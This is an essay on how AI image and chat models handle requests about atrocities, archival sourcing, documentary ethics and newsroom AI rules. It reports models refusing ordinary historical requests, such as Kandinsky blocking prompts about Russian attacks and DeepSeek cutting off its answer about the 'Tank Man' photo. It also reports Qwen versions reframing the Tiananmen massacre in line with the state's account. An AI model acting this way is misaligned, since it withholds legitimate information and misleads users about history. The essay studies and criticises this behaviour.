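The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to contest it. Separate EU rules require hosting companies to keep terrorist content for six months after removing it. Neither law creates a lasting archive for war-crimes investigators, so they still rely heavily on groups like Mnemonic to copy footage before it disappears.

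Moderators also do better with explicit material than with disguised hatred. CyberWell reports that platforms removed 63.5 percent of the antisemitic posts it collected, and that the posts left online mostly relied on coded language, humour and disclaimers. Image filters that react to gore and trigger words could easily repeat both mistakes by blocking documentary pictures and allowing hateful jokes.

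### Whether models refuse some atrocities more than others

There is little evidence on this. Nobody seems to have given current image or video generators the same request about different atrocities, such as Nanjing, Srebrenica, Rwanda and Tiananmen, and published the refusal rates.

Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked for pictures of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Kandinsky, an image generator from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, blocked 49 percent of the prompts. It blocked every prompt about a Russian attack but produced some pictures of NATO attacks, which never happened. The researchers had also planned prompts with Ukraine as the attacker or liberator, but they dropped them because Kandinsky refused any prompt containing the word "Ukraine".

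The filter matched the Kremlin's position only loosely, since it also blocked some prompts about cities "liberated by Russia". The results date from March 2024, and both models have probably changed since then.

The evidence on how image generators handle China's censored history is mostly second-hand. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on image filters, mentions reports that Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG blocks prompts about Tiananmen Square. Google's Gemini was also criticised over Tiananmen, but it was readily producing pictures of the protests by the end of that week, according to Al Jazeera's *Google’s Gemini criticised over China images amid anti-‘woke’ backlash*. Adam Ni, who co-edits a newsletter on China, defended Gemini's caution, arguing that one picture could hardly show both the weeks of hopeful demonstrations and the crackdown that ended them. That is a fair point about single pictures, but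 it is a better reason for making several, or adding a caption, than for refusing to make any.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested American generators on everyday subjects, including politics, in 31 combinations of language and place. In January 2025, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused 72 percent of political prompts set in mainland China and 50 percent of those set in Russia, compared with under 17 percent for the English-speaking countries. It also refused 66 percent for Taiwan, whose government doesn't ban pictures of its politicians, and 52 percent for Ukraine in Ukrainian. General caution about tense regions, or about languages other than English, might therefore explain the pattern better than deference to censors. By April 2026 the problem had mostly gone. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20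 percent of prompts in any category, with no major skew between places, and Google's Imagen refused none. These results don't show how the generators would handle prompts about a massacre.

The evidence is better for models that describe pictures. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed Chinese and American models images related to subjects that China censors. Alibaba's own service for its Qwen model answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images, and almost none about the Tiananmen massacre. It answered far more about the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed millions, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the refusals.

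When an American company hosted Qwen, the model answered 98 percent of the sensitive prompts in English but only 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. Much of the censorship therefore came from filters around the model, which another host can leave out. The rest was probably in the model itself, so an outside company that builds a museum guide on Qwen would inherit it.

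Newer models may refuse less but distort more. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of Qwen. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent of responses, while answers that promoted the Chinese government's account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent. One such answer described the tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". The exact figures deserve some caution, because AI judges labelled the responses and human experts often disagreed about what counted as promoting the official account. Still, a falling refusal rate doesn't show that a model has become more honest about history.

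Text models vary a lot. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 of them on factual claims critical of China, including the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. Ten models treated these much like other political topics. Compliance by the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell by 64 points, and its provider blocked 55 of 200 such prompts.

American companies have a milder version of the problem. *An Export We Don’t Want*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a test of ten American and Chinese models. Requests for material criticising the authorities failed 34 percent of the time for countries that punish such criticism and 14 percent for freer ones. The testers sent their prompts from Australia, where Chinese law doesn't apply. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick still refused to make a flyer against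 Xi Jinping and noted that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. A model that refuses a flyer on these grounds might also refuse to depict a massacre that a government denies.

Providers could settle much of this with an inexpensive test. They could write one prompt, change only the place, date and perpetrator to cover fifty atrocities, run each version in several languages, and publish the refusal rates.

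### When a refusal takes nothing away

A good reply to the case against refusing is that declining to make a synthetic image removes no photograph, film or testimony from the record. YouTube's removals were much worse because the Syrian videos, unlike a generated picture of Aleppo, were evidence, and some may have been the only copies.

This reply is right about evidence. But historical erasure also covers events whose record survives but is never shown, so it matters whether the user can still reach that record. For example, nobody needs a synthetic version of the photograph of a man with shopping bags facing a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and the user loses nothing if a chatbot refuses to make one but will identify the real one. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) reports that in January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot began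 to identify the photograph, giving its name and date, and then cut itself off with an apology. Unlike a refusal to make a synthetic version, this refusal blocked the user's route to the real photograph.

A user inside China may have few other ways to see the Tiananmen Square massacre depicted. Hu (2025), in *China Uses Artificial Intelligence to Eliminate References to the Tiananmen Square Massacre*, describes leaked documents about the use of AI to remove even indirect references to the killings. The system flags a banana and four apples arranged to imitate the man facing the tanks, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Censorship Erases Tiananmen History* (2025).

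The reply is weaker for events that nobody photographed, because the model has no real picture to send the user to. A model that declines to make a fake photograph can still offer a drawing, a map or the words of witnesses, so that the user can learn about the event. If it refuses those as well, it gives the user no help. The reply also fails if models repeatedly refuse requests about the dead of the same group. Refusing every pupil who asks about a massacre could greatly affect what the public knows about it, even though a single refusal has no effect.

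Declining to generate a single photorealistic image usually does little harm. Providers should need a much stronger reason to refuse the whole subject, because that usually does more harm.

### What a useful refusal says and offers

*R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model, when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and described itself as helpful and harmless. Ryan and colleagues found that Alibaba's service returned an error about "inappropriate content" and that the service for GLM, another Chinese model, returned a blank. A pupil who gets one of these responses can't tell whether the event happened, whether the question was improper or whether the software broke.

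A better refusal begins by confirming that the event happened, so that nobody mistakes the refusal for doubt. It then identifies what the model won't make, explains why, and offers something the model can do immediately. For the killings in Beijing, the model might write: "Chinese troops killed civilians in Beijing on 3 and 4 June 1989. I won't make a lifelike photograph of the shooting, because people could take it for a real one. I can draw the scene, map the army's route into the city, or help you find photographs from that night."

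The user who asks for a picture of well-fed prisoners also needs a correction. The model can state that the SS starved prisoners at Buchenwald and offer to describe their rations. It shouldn't accuse the user of denial, because the user may be a fifteen-year-old who saw such a picture online and wondered whether it was true. The model could also offer to explain why people make these pictures, which would help the teenager without giving a denier anything to post.

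The model should also say when it is refusing, rather than quietly substitute a milder scene. Someone who knows that a model has refused can look elsewhere, but Yang and colleagues warn that a fluent retelling gives no sign that anything is missing.

A separate filter often blocks the picture, and the user sees only a standard error message. Providers could pass the filter's reason back to the chat model, which can use the conversation to suggest a version that fits the user's purpose and that the filter would allow. The message should also include a link for appeals, so that the provider learns which lessons it is blocking.

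## Looking for the genuine record first

Before making or refusing a picture of an atrocity, a model with a search tool can check whether a real one exists. Documentary researchers already work in this order. In 2023, Rachel Antell and Jennifer Petrucelli, who find old pictures and footage for films, searched at length for a photograph of a woman from the early 1900s and became confident that none existed. They then watched a cut of the film and saw a picture of her that the filmmakers had generated. The filmmakers didn't know how they would tell viewers, Antell recalls in the Society of American Archivists' podcast *Archives in Context Season 9 Episode 6* (2026).

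Antell and Petrucelli couldn't tell by looking that the portrait was fake. They became suspicious only because they had searched first. They had also learned from the search that probably no photograph of this woman survives, which the film's viewers would never have found out.

### Why researchers search before they create

Archival producers search widely for archives with collections on the subject, then return for particular moments as the edit takes shape. They log where every item came from and who holds the rights. Stephanie Jenkins, who makes historical documentaries with Ken Burns, expects to gather photographs from about 200 archives for a series on the years after the American Civil War. Rights are often complicated because one party may own a print and another the copyright, and a film may need a licence from both. Antell steers filmmakers towards archives whose staff know what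 is and isn't in their collections.

People can investigate who took a genuine photograph and why, and argue about the answers. Searching also turns up pictures that historians didn't have. In 2020 the grandson of Johann Niemann, deputy commander of the Sobibor death camp, gave the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum an album with 62 pictures from the camp. It became the first published collection of photographs of Sobibor in operation. If a museum has already filled such a gap with a synthetic picture, its visitors have less reason to look for genuine ones at home.

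The main argument against searching first is that it takes time and money. Jenkins says that footage from American local television news can cost $24,000 per minute, if a filmmaker can get access at all. A village museum could generate a scene for almost nothing. But a model can still tell the museum that the footage exists, and many older photographs are free to use.

### The Archival Producers Alliance guide

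After seeing the generated portrait, Antell and Petrucelli contacted Jenkins, and the three founded the Archival Producers Alliance. More than 100 documentary makers signed its open letter that autumn. According to Nieman Lab's *Documentary filmmakers publish new AI ethics guidelines. Are news broadcasters next?* (2024), the Alliance alleged in the letter that members had been pressured to use fake, AI-generated historical pictures and newspaper clippings to make productions cheaper and faster. A committee of 17 members met weekly from January to March 2024 to draft a guide. Lawyers, insurers, filmmakers and the wider membership commented on it, and the Alliance published *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) that September.

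The guide starts with primary sources, which in a documentary are recordings and pictures made at the time of the events. The Alliance accepts that these may be biased, but notes that researchers can find out who owned them and what their makers intended. Generated pictures, by contrast, have "perceived authority, yet no accountability of authorship". The Alliance also warns that most models draw on an incomplete record, because archives haven't digitised most of their physical film, photographs and sound. Image models therefore have the least data on events whose pictures haven't been digitised.

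The Alliance's main worry about synthetic material that could pass for archive footage is that someone may later copy it from a released film into a lesson or another documentary, where nobody knows its origin, "forever muddying the historical record". The Alliance doesn't ban such material, but it asks filmmakers to take as much care over it as over a traditional re-enactment, and to be especially diligent about telling viewers when they create or alter footage of a real event. CBS News was stricter, telling Nieman Lab in 2024 that it didn't allow AI to recreate historical events.

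Generating a scene differs from re-enacting it mainly in cost. Antell argues that a director who spends thousands of dollars on actors and cameras will research the scene carefully, while someone with a free and fast generator may not bother. A prompt about an atrocity can therefore produce the wrong uniform or an impossible building before anyone has checked the historical record.

The Alliance recommends disclosure to the production team as well as to the audience. Jenkins explains in Howzell's *Archival Producers Alliance* that people can lose track of which pictures are synthetic because a documentary can take five or ten years and its staff may live in different countries. The guide recommends a temporary watermark during editing and a cue sheet that logs every generated item's prompt, software version, date, place in the film, and any reference material with its copyright status. Jenkins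 would also label generated material in pitches to funders as unusable in the finished film (Squire, 2026, *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*). A memorial could keep the same log for an exhibition.

For audiences, the guide suggests on-screen text, a narrator's explanation or a visual signal such as an unusual frame. Antell told Howzell that filmmakers wouldn't be keen to put "generated by AI" across a scene, because it interrupts the story. But a frame is a poor signal for a massacre scene, because someone who sees a ten-second clip online won't know what the frame means. The Alliance also warns against relying only on a notice at the start or end of a film, because people show excerpts.

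The guide also advises filmmakers to keep a source in its original form or tell viewers how it was changed. An animated photograph, for example, may imply that someone had a film camera at the event. Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th*, which Netflix scheduled for release on 4 December 2026, uses AI to animate archive photographs. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), DuVernay defends this by saying that the film doesn't fabricate people or their words, and reports that viewers feel closer to the period. Few viewers would believe that anyone filmed the 1860s, but they could much more easily mistake an animated photograph from 1944 for real film, so the Alliance's warning matters more for photographs from that period.

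The guide has two weaknesses. It exempts retouching, restoration and upscaling as minor alterations, although even these can alter a victim's face. It is also voluntary, and Jenkins acknowledges that the Alliance cannot police it. Still, dozens of organisations and more than 50 filmmakers had endorsed it by its launch, and the application form shared by many documentary funders now directs filmmakers to it.

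The Alliance seems to have added to the guide since 2024 rather than revised it. Jenkins says the group wrote it to outlast changes in technology and thinks it still holds up. A companion toolkit gives practical help with tracking and crediting generated material. The founders then helped set up the Trust in Archives Initiative, which released separate tools for archives in April 2026.

### What the record leaves out

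Searching first doesn't always turn up a good photograph, and a genuine one may show mainly what the perpetrators wanted to show. SS photographers took the pictures in the Auschwitz Album, which shows Hungarian Jews arriving at Birkenau in 1944. Its original title was "Resettlement of the Jews from Hungary". A model that used this title without comment would repeat a Nazi euphemism for murder. Another album, which probably belonged to the SS officer Karl-Friedrich Höcker, has more than a hundred pictures of how the camp's officers lived. It is excellent evidence about them but shows almost nothing of their victims.

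In Ynetnews, the media scholar Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann argues that AI cannot generate the perpetrator's perspective found in many Nazi photographs. A user can ask for a scene from where a guard stood, but no guard chose that angle, so the image can't show what a guard thought worth photographing.

Some crimes left no known photographs, including the killing inside the gas chambers. Crane (2008), in *The Special Case of Four Auschwitz Photographs*, notes that the Nazis appear not to have taken any, though they may have destroyed the evidence. Other records are lost through neglect. Jenkins cites an estimate that 80 percent of American local television news is lost, and for many communities that footage was the first filmed record of their history.

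Archives also withhold some of their pictures. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities avoid showing images of people who have died, and Australian archives often warn readers about such images or limit access to them. Archives elsewhere may restrict pictures of naked or dying people because the people shown never agreed to be photographed and their families may still be alive. The University of Virginia Library's AI protocol for archives includes default restrictions and a review process, and it distinguishes between letting an AI system retrieve a record and letting a developer train on it.

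A model should not generate a substitute for a restricted picture. If a community has decided not to show its dead, a substitute defeats the purpose of that decision. The model can instead tell the user that the archive holds pictures, explain why access is limited and give the archive's contact details.

### Four photographs from Birkenau

In August 1944 a prisoner at Birkenau took four photographs that most British teaching materials leave out. He belonged to the Sonderkommando, the Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to dispose of the bodies. Most sources call him only Alex, and several identify him as Alberto Errera, a Greek officer. He took two of the pictures from inside a dark gas chamber, and they show bodies burning in the open. He took the other two outside, without aiming. One shows undressed women on their way to be murdered, and the other shows little except trees. With help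 from the Polish underground, the prisoners smuggled the film out in a toothpaste tube.

The photographs caused a dispute when they appeared in *Mémoire des camps*, a 2001 exhibition in Paris. In the catalogue, the art historian Georges Didi-Huberman called them acts of resistance. Gustafsson recounts in *In Spite of All (Malgré tout)* that Claude Lanzmann attacked this view in an interview with *Le Monde*. Lanzmann's Holocaust documentary *Shoah* (1985) uses witnesses and footage of the sites filmed decades later, with no archive pictures. The critics Gérard Wajcman and Elisabeth Pagnoux then joined the attack in the journal *Les Temps modernes*.

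In Gisinger and Didi-Huberman's *Understanding through photography* (2020), Didi-Huberman summarizes his opponent Lanzmann as holding that anyone who feels a need for photographic proof of the genocide is already in denial. Lanzmann might have put it differently. Wajcman similarly accused Didi-Huberman of accepting the deniers' premise that the Holocaust still needs proving, and of treating the photographs like Christian icons. Critics also feared that the four photographs, which show only partial views, would come to stand for the whole genocide, and that some visitors would look at them for a thrill.

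Didi-Huberman replied that the prisoners themselves had wanted proof. They took an enormous risk to get it at a time when the world didn't know about the killing or preferred to ignore it. He also thought his critics were asking for the impossible, because no picture can show the whole Holocaust, and rejecting each one for being incomplete would mean rejecting them all. If the horror defies imagination, he wrote in *Images in Spite of All* (2012), "each image snatched from such an experience becomes all the more necessary".

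The most controversial sentence in Didi-Huberman's original essay was "In order to know, we must imagine for ourselves." Crane takes "imagine" to mean studying an image closely, together with its history and the other images in the series, without pretending to feel what the victims felt. This is more convincing than the reading of some others, who took the sentence as an invitation to speculate about a crime that historians have documented thoroughly.

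The treatment of the four photographs shows why that effort matters. Publishers have cropped out the black areas around the burning bodies and straightened the tilted figures. Someone retouched the women, which made them look young and attractive. The cropped pictures are easier to read, but the black areas were evidence that the photographer was hiding inside the building. Didi-Huberman wanted people to see all four together and uncropped.

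Didi-Huberman has the better case on what photographs can teach, because a viewer can learn where the photographer stood and what he risked. But Lanzmann was right to resist the demand for proof, since documents and testimony establish the genocide without these photographs, and a gap in the visual record gives deniers no argument.

### What the dispute implies for invented pictures

Neither man was discussing generative AI, so applying their arguments to it is a matter of inference.

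Lanzmann's argument probably applies even more strongly to an invented photograph of a gas chamber than to a real one from Birkenau. Generating such a picture would accept the demand for visual proof without meeting it, and deniers would gladly expose the picture as fake. In 1994 Lanzmann attacked Steven Spielberg's *Schindler's List* for dramatising the genocide, although its audience at least knew they were watching actors. A model could instead follow the example of *Shoah* by quoting witnesses and finding recent pictures of the place where the killing happened.

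Didi-Huberman asked viewers to use their imagination on something that survived the event, so his defence of imagination doesn't readily extend to generated pictures. A user could argue that if people must imagine an event in order to know it, a generated picture would help them, and that no picture is complete anyway. But nobody at Birkenau risked anything to make a generated picture, and any black border in it would be an imitation. It also supplies details that viewers would otherwise have to imagine for themselves.

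His argument leaves more room for an honest drawing. Didi-Huberman valued montage, which places images and texts side by side so that viewers compare them. A new drawing of an unphotographed massacre could be placed beside a witness's statement and a map in this way, as long as nobody could mistake it for a document. Some survivors have already made such drawings. David Olère, who survived the Sonderkommando, drew the gas chambers after the war, and a model should find his drawings before it makes its own.

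Both arguments therefore count against inventing a photorealistic image, though they differ on whether to show the real photographs. A chatbot can describe the four photographs first and let the user decide whether to see them, so it doesn't have to settle that question for everyone.

Lanzmann's argument is harder to apply to massacres that governments still deny. He could dismiss the need for proof because the Holocaust is well documented, but survivors of a recent killing may need proof badly. Their need is a strong reason to search for real footage, but it doesn't justify generating pictures, which can't prove anything about the event.

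### Tracing photographs among fakes

Even a famous photograph can have the wrong caption for decades. "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa" shows a German about to shoot a man kneeling at the edge of a pit. According to Ynetnews, the historian Jürgen Matthäus established in 2025 that the killing took place on 28 July 1941 in Berdychiv, a different Ukrainian town. As part of this work, Matthäus used analytical AI, which looks for patterns in existing material and doesn't generate anything new.

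Wrong captions can damage trust in a whole collection. Feyertag's essay *The Art of Vision and the Ethics of the Gaze*, in the journal transversal, compares the French dispute with the scandal over the first exhibition in Germany and Austria about the crimes of the Wehrmacht, the German army under the Nazis. The organisers had given some photographs false or poorly researched captions.

Synthetic pictures make this research harder. Historians identify a place partly by comparing buildings, landscapes and uniforms across photographs. If someone posts several convincing "new views" of the fortress at Berdychiv, researchers must rule them out before they can use the real photographs. Ebbrecht-Hartmann fears that fakes will gradually become reference points. A historian might then doubt a real photograph because it doesn't match a fake one.

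Archives aren't well prepared for AI's effects. Antell and Jenkins asked about 60 people at a conference of moving-image archivists whether AI's effect on their institutions concerned them. Everyone raised a hand, but only about three had a plan. Antell adds that people have begun to submit synthetic material to archives. The toolkit described in the Trust in Archives Initiative's *New Tools to Support Archives in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) includes questions archivists can ask about a record's authenticity before accepting it. American federal agencies are working on the same problem, but their recommendations on authenticity and provenance, FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), were still a draft for public comment in August.

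### How a model can search

More people now depend on chatbots to find this material. A 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Germans by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva found that 18.6 percent of the Americans and 12.7 percent of the Germans had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. In the 2026 essay, Makhortykh writes that good material is plentiful and blames automated systems for much of the failure to get it to people. Search engines don't necessarily rank memorial institutions first, and chatbots may make this worse by answering questions directly, so users don't need to follow a link.

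When the rights allow, the chatbot should therefore show the photograph itself and name the institution that holds it, rather than only link to it at the bottom of an answer. Makhortykh thinks AI systems could guide people towards memorials or away from them, depending on how developers design the systems.

The model first has to work out which event the user means. A village may have several names in different languages, and a town may have suffered more than one massacre. Searching under each name and a range of dates makes the model less likely to return a picture of a different crime. It should then look for the institution that holds the original, because an image on social media may have lost its caption or be synthetic.

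After finding the original, a model still needs to establish what it shows. Chen, writing on a Princeton University blog, distinguishes authentication, which concerns an item's provenance, from verification, which concerns what it depicts. The re-staged picture of children in oversized uniforms at Auschwitz is a real photograph from the camp, so it would pass authentication, but it would fail verification as a record of how the SS treated children. A model should therefore report historians' conclusions about a picture along with the archive's caption.

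For the Birkenau photographs, a good answer would contain roughly this:

| Detail | What the model should report |
|---|---|
| Event | The murder of Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the burning of their bodies |
| Date | August 1944 |
| Photographer | A Sonderkommando prisoner known as Alex, possibly Alberto Errera |
| Where to find them | The Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum |
| Rights | Check with the museum before publishing |
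| Version | All four pictures, uncropped and without retouching |
| Warning | Dead bodies, and naked women shortly before their murder |

The warning should come before the picture and be specific enough for a teacher to decide whether the picture suits the class. "Sensitive content" is too vague for that. If the model can't identify the photographer or the date, it should leave that detail open, because a plausible guess may end up in a caption.

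If the search finds nothing, the model should write "I found no photograph online" rather than "no photograph exists", because many archives remain undigitised. A chatbot that has searched for thirty seconds can't be as sure as Antell and Petrucelli, who could be confident that no portrait existed only after a long search. The model can also suggest whom to ask, such as a regional archive or a survivors' association.

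## Choosing between a photograph-like image, a drawing, a map and words

If the search finds no photograph that the user can show, the model has to offer something else, such as a lifelike scene, a drawing, a comic, a map or a written account. Each could be accurate about the same massacre. But viewers take much more of what they see in a lifelike scene as recorded fact than in a map, so whoever makes the scene needs to know much more about the event.

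### What each form leads a viewer to believe

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that people treat photographs as evidence because they associate them with a camera. People also tend to trust photorealistic generated images, even though no camera took them. Someone looking at a photorealistic image of an execution will tend to believe that a photographer was there and that everything in the frame was present, down to the soldiers' boots. A witness who never looked at the boots can leave them out of a statement, but a model has to invent them to make the soldiers look real.

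A photograph-like image also makes the words beside it more convincing. Kim Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, calls this the "truthiness effect" in Whiteman's *These images aren't real*, a CNN report from 2023. A photograph makes the claims it accompanies easier to understand and remember, which helps a true account but presumably helps a false one too. Wade adds that doctored photographs of public events changed what people remembered even when researchers warned them about the editing, so a label may not undo the effect.

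Viewers expect less accuracy from an ink or charcoal drawing than from a photograph-like image. Matthew Abbott, an Australian photojournalist, told Inside Imaging that audiences understand an illustration as something an artist made from testimony, and that illustrations can move people as much as photographs do. A drawing can also leave a face blank, or fade out where the witness's view ended. It can still mislead, though. If it shows six soldiers, people will probably believe there were six. The photographer David Dare Parker suggested comparing images made from testimony to police sketches or court drawings. The police sketch is the closer comparison because it is drawn from a witness's description, whereas a court artist can see the defendant.

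A comic suits events that took several hours. Each panel can be labeled with the name of the witness it is based on, and two panels can show conflicting versions. Art Spiegelman's *Maus* tells a survivor's story of Auschwitz, but it draws Jews as mice and Germans as cats, so readers don't take its drawings for a record of what people looked like. Animation is riskier because it has to supply every movement between the moments a witness described, and viewers may take the pace of the killing for fact. Playing a recording of the witness's voice over still drawings requires less invention.

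A map or timeline leads people to believe claims about where and when things happened. It doesn't need faces, weather or blood, so its maker has far fewer missing details to fill in. But it can look more precise than the evidence. If a witness remembers trucks "near the mill", a sharp dot looks like a measurement, while a shaded area better reflects what the witness remembers. A map can also make people trust a picture attached to it. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Google removed an image generator from Google Earth in 2026 after people shared misleading reconstructions made with it.

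Words express uncertainty best. "Thirty or forty people" has no good visual equivalent, because a picture has to show some number. If the writer identifies the source, readers also know that they are relying on somebody's word. But people forget words more easily than pictures, which is a large part of why campaigners and editors want pictures.

### How much violence to show

The choice depends on which fact the picture is meant to teach. When South African police fired on protesters at Sharpeville in 1960, Ian Berry's photographs supported his testimony that police had shot people in the back as they ran away, according to Havlin's *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography* (2023). The important detail is which way people were facing, and a diagram with arrows for the crowd and a line for the police could show that without depicting any wounds.

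A drawing can usually show the moment just before or after the shooting, since bound hands and civilian clothes already show much of what distinguishes a massacre from a battle. A comic can have the killing happen between two panels. Restraint is harder in a photorealistic scene, because a lifelike shooting without blood looks either fake or harmless. A written account may need to be the most explicit, because a detail like "shot in the back of the head" is evidence of an execution, which the word "killed" would leave out.

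Newsrooms publish distressing photographs when editors think the public needs to see them. The Associated Press normally avoided nudity, but in 1972, after some argument, its editors sent out a picture of a naked, burned nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. In 2015 many newspapers printed a photograph of two-year-old Alan Kurdi's body on a Turkish beach, while others chose a picture that hid his face.

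A senior editor typically decides whether to publish a disturbing picture, after asking whether it tells readers something that words can't and whether the victim's relatives know about the death. Cropping the picture or printing it on an inside page may make it acceptable, and websites often put a warning in front of it. Media Helping Media's *Publishing disturbing material* (2026), a training page, asks whether journalists have a responsibility to shield audiences from trauma and stress.

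The best argument for printing a graphic photograph of an atrocity is that it is evidence of something people would rather not believe. A generated image would upset the victims' relatives without proving anything, so a newsroom should accept less violence in a generated image than in a real photograph.

### What news organisations allow

The Associated Press published standards in 2023 that treat AI output as unvetted source material. AP bars staff from using AI to add or remove anything in a photograph, video or recording, and it refuses to distribute generated pictures that depict reality falsely. It makes an exception when an AI illustration is itself the subject of a story, so it could show readers a fake massacre photograph in order to report that it was fake. The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI* notes that such illustrations need accurate attribution.

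AP revised its guidelines in 2026. MediaPost's summary, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), covers translation, transcription, headlines and similar tasks, and mentions no change to the rules on pictures.

The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun adopted AI guidelines on 1 November 2026. According to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), the newspaper sorts uses of AI into supporting, organising and generating, and explains to readers when generation plays a large part. But it doesn't publish images or video that its reporters make with AI. Read literally, that rules out an AI-generated charcoal drawing as well as a fake photograph.

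World Press Photo, which runs a major photojournalism contest, reasoned in 2023 that generative tools can't create photographs, because a photograph "captures light on a sensor or film". DIYPhotography's *World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI-generated imagery* reports that it barred generated images that year from Open Format, the category that had had the loosest rules. AI Directory's *World Press Photo bans AI-generated images, tightens editing rules* says that for the 2026 contest, every entry had to come from a camera, and using AI to fill in part of a picture meant disqualification.

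World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* permits limited noise reduction in contest entries but bans AI enlarging tools, since they add information the camera never captured. The Archival Producers Alliance counts upscaling as a minor alteration, so a documentary could follow the Alliance's guide and still include an upscaled portrait that would disqualify a photographer from the contest.

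The New York Times has found that such a rule can be hard to follow. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* that the newspaper's photo department told contributors in late November 2026 not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for now. Some functions in the new version may use generative AI without making this clear to the photographer.

These organisations agree that a generated picture must not pass as a news photograph. They differ on small edits and, more importantly for an atrocity without photographs, on drawings. AP's 2023 ban concerns false depictions of reality, which leaves some room to argue for an obvious illustration, while Asahi's ban leaves none. World Press Photo's rules apply only to contest entries, so they don't stop a newspaper from printing a generated map.

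The rules are also still changing. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, is revising its ethics code for the first time in 12 years and lists AI first among its reasons, according to Noveck's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). Jane Barrett of Reuters told the Columbia Journalism Review in July 2026 that publishers need to keep reviewing their policies because AI changes so fast.

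A model has to check with the editor which rules apply. If the newsroom forbids generated pictures, the model can still write a human illustrator a brief listing what each witness saw. Such a brief would be useful at any of these organisations.

### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

On 28 April 2021, tens of thousands of Colombians began protesting against a proposed tax rise, corruption and police brutality. The protests lasted for months, and a UN report found the police responsible for at least 28 deaths. For the second anniversary, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted AI-generated pictures on Twitter. Amnesty also shared them on an Instagram account with more than a million followers, according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

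One AI-generated picture used by Amnesty showed police dragging away a woman draped in a Colombian flag. Another had text accusing officers of raping women and LGBTI people at the protests. The abuses were real, but Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) lists many mistakes in the pictures: the flag's stripes were in the wrong order, the names on the uniforms were gibberish, and faces and hands were warped. A small note in the bottom left corner read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence."

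Amnesty, which had consulted partner organisations in Colombia, told Gizmodo that it wanted to show the abuses "without endangering anyone who was present". Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and the authorities were prosecuting some of those who hadn't. Amnesty added that many of the abuses happened in the dark, after the security forces had cut the electricity. It told Vice that it had used vivid colours and left imperfections in so that nobody would mistake the pictures for photographs.

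Photojournalists objected strongly. Juancho Torres, who works in Bogotá, asked what credibility anyone has after publishing AI-generated images. Torres said that reporters and photographers had risked their lives to record the protests, and that one friend had lost an eye. Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights video network WITNESS, warned that activists already have to answer claims that their genuine footage is fake, and that Amnesty's pictures would make this worse. The media scholar Roland Meyer said the pictures devalued the work of photographers whose images had probably helped to train the software.

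Gareth Sella, whom Colombian police had blinded in the left eye at a protest, defended Amnesty. More than 100 protesters were in jail, many with disproportionate sentences, and others feared that the police would come for them next. "Hiding our identities seems sensible to me," Sella said in a statement that Pedestrian.TV quotes.

Amnesty then removed the pictures. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, said the argument about AI was distracting people from the victims. Amnesty promised not to use generated images again until it had a clear policy, according to PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’*.

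Alternatives Humanitaires' *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering in the age of images* (2025) concludes that the backlash seems to have set a precedent for other organisations for now, although smaller groups have continued to experiment.

### Which objections apply to a drawing

Sella was right about the danger, but it is a reason to hide people's identities, which Amnesty could also have done with a drawing or by blurring the faces in some of the thousands of real photographs. One victim, Leidy Cadena Torres, was willing to appear, and Amnesty's posts included an interview with her. She had lost an eye in the protests and sought asylum in Norway.

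A generated face may not be completely safe either. It could resemble a real protester by chance, and Makhortykh and colleagues point out that researchers have extracted training pictures from image generators.

Several of the objections would also apply to a generated cartoon. A wrong flag would still be an error, the software may still have learned from photographers' work without their consent, and the cartoon would still take the place of pictures that people risked their lives to take. Meyer's complaint that image generators turn the world into a cliché probably applies to cartoons as well. Amnesty could have dealt with most of these objections by paying a photographer or hiring an illustrator, both of which the artist Molly Crabapple recommended.

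Gregory's objection applies mainly to photorealistic images. A government that wants to dismiss phone footage of a beating as fake can point to Amnesty's lifelike pictures as proof that human rights groups fabricate such scenes. A charcoal drawing would be much less useful to it. Gregory's objection is the most serious one because the harm falls on people who had nothing to do with the picture, including small local groups whose only evidence may be a video.

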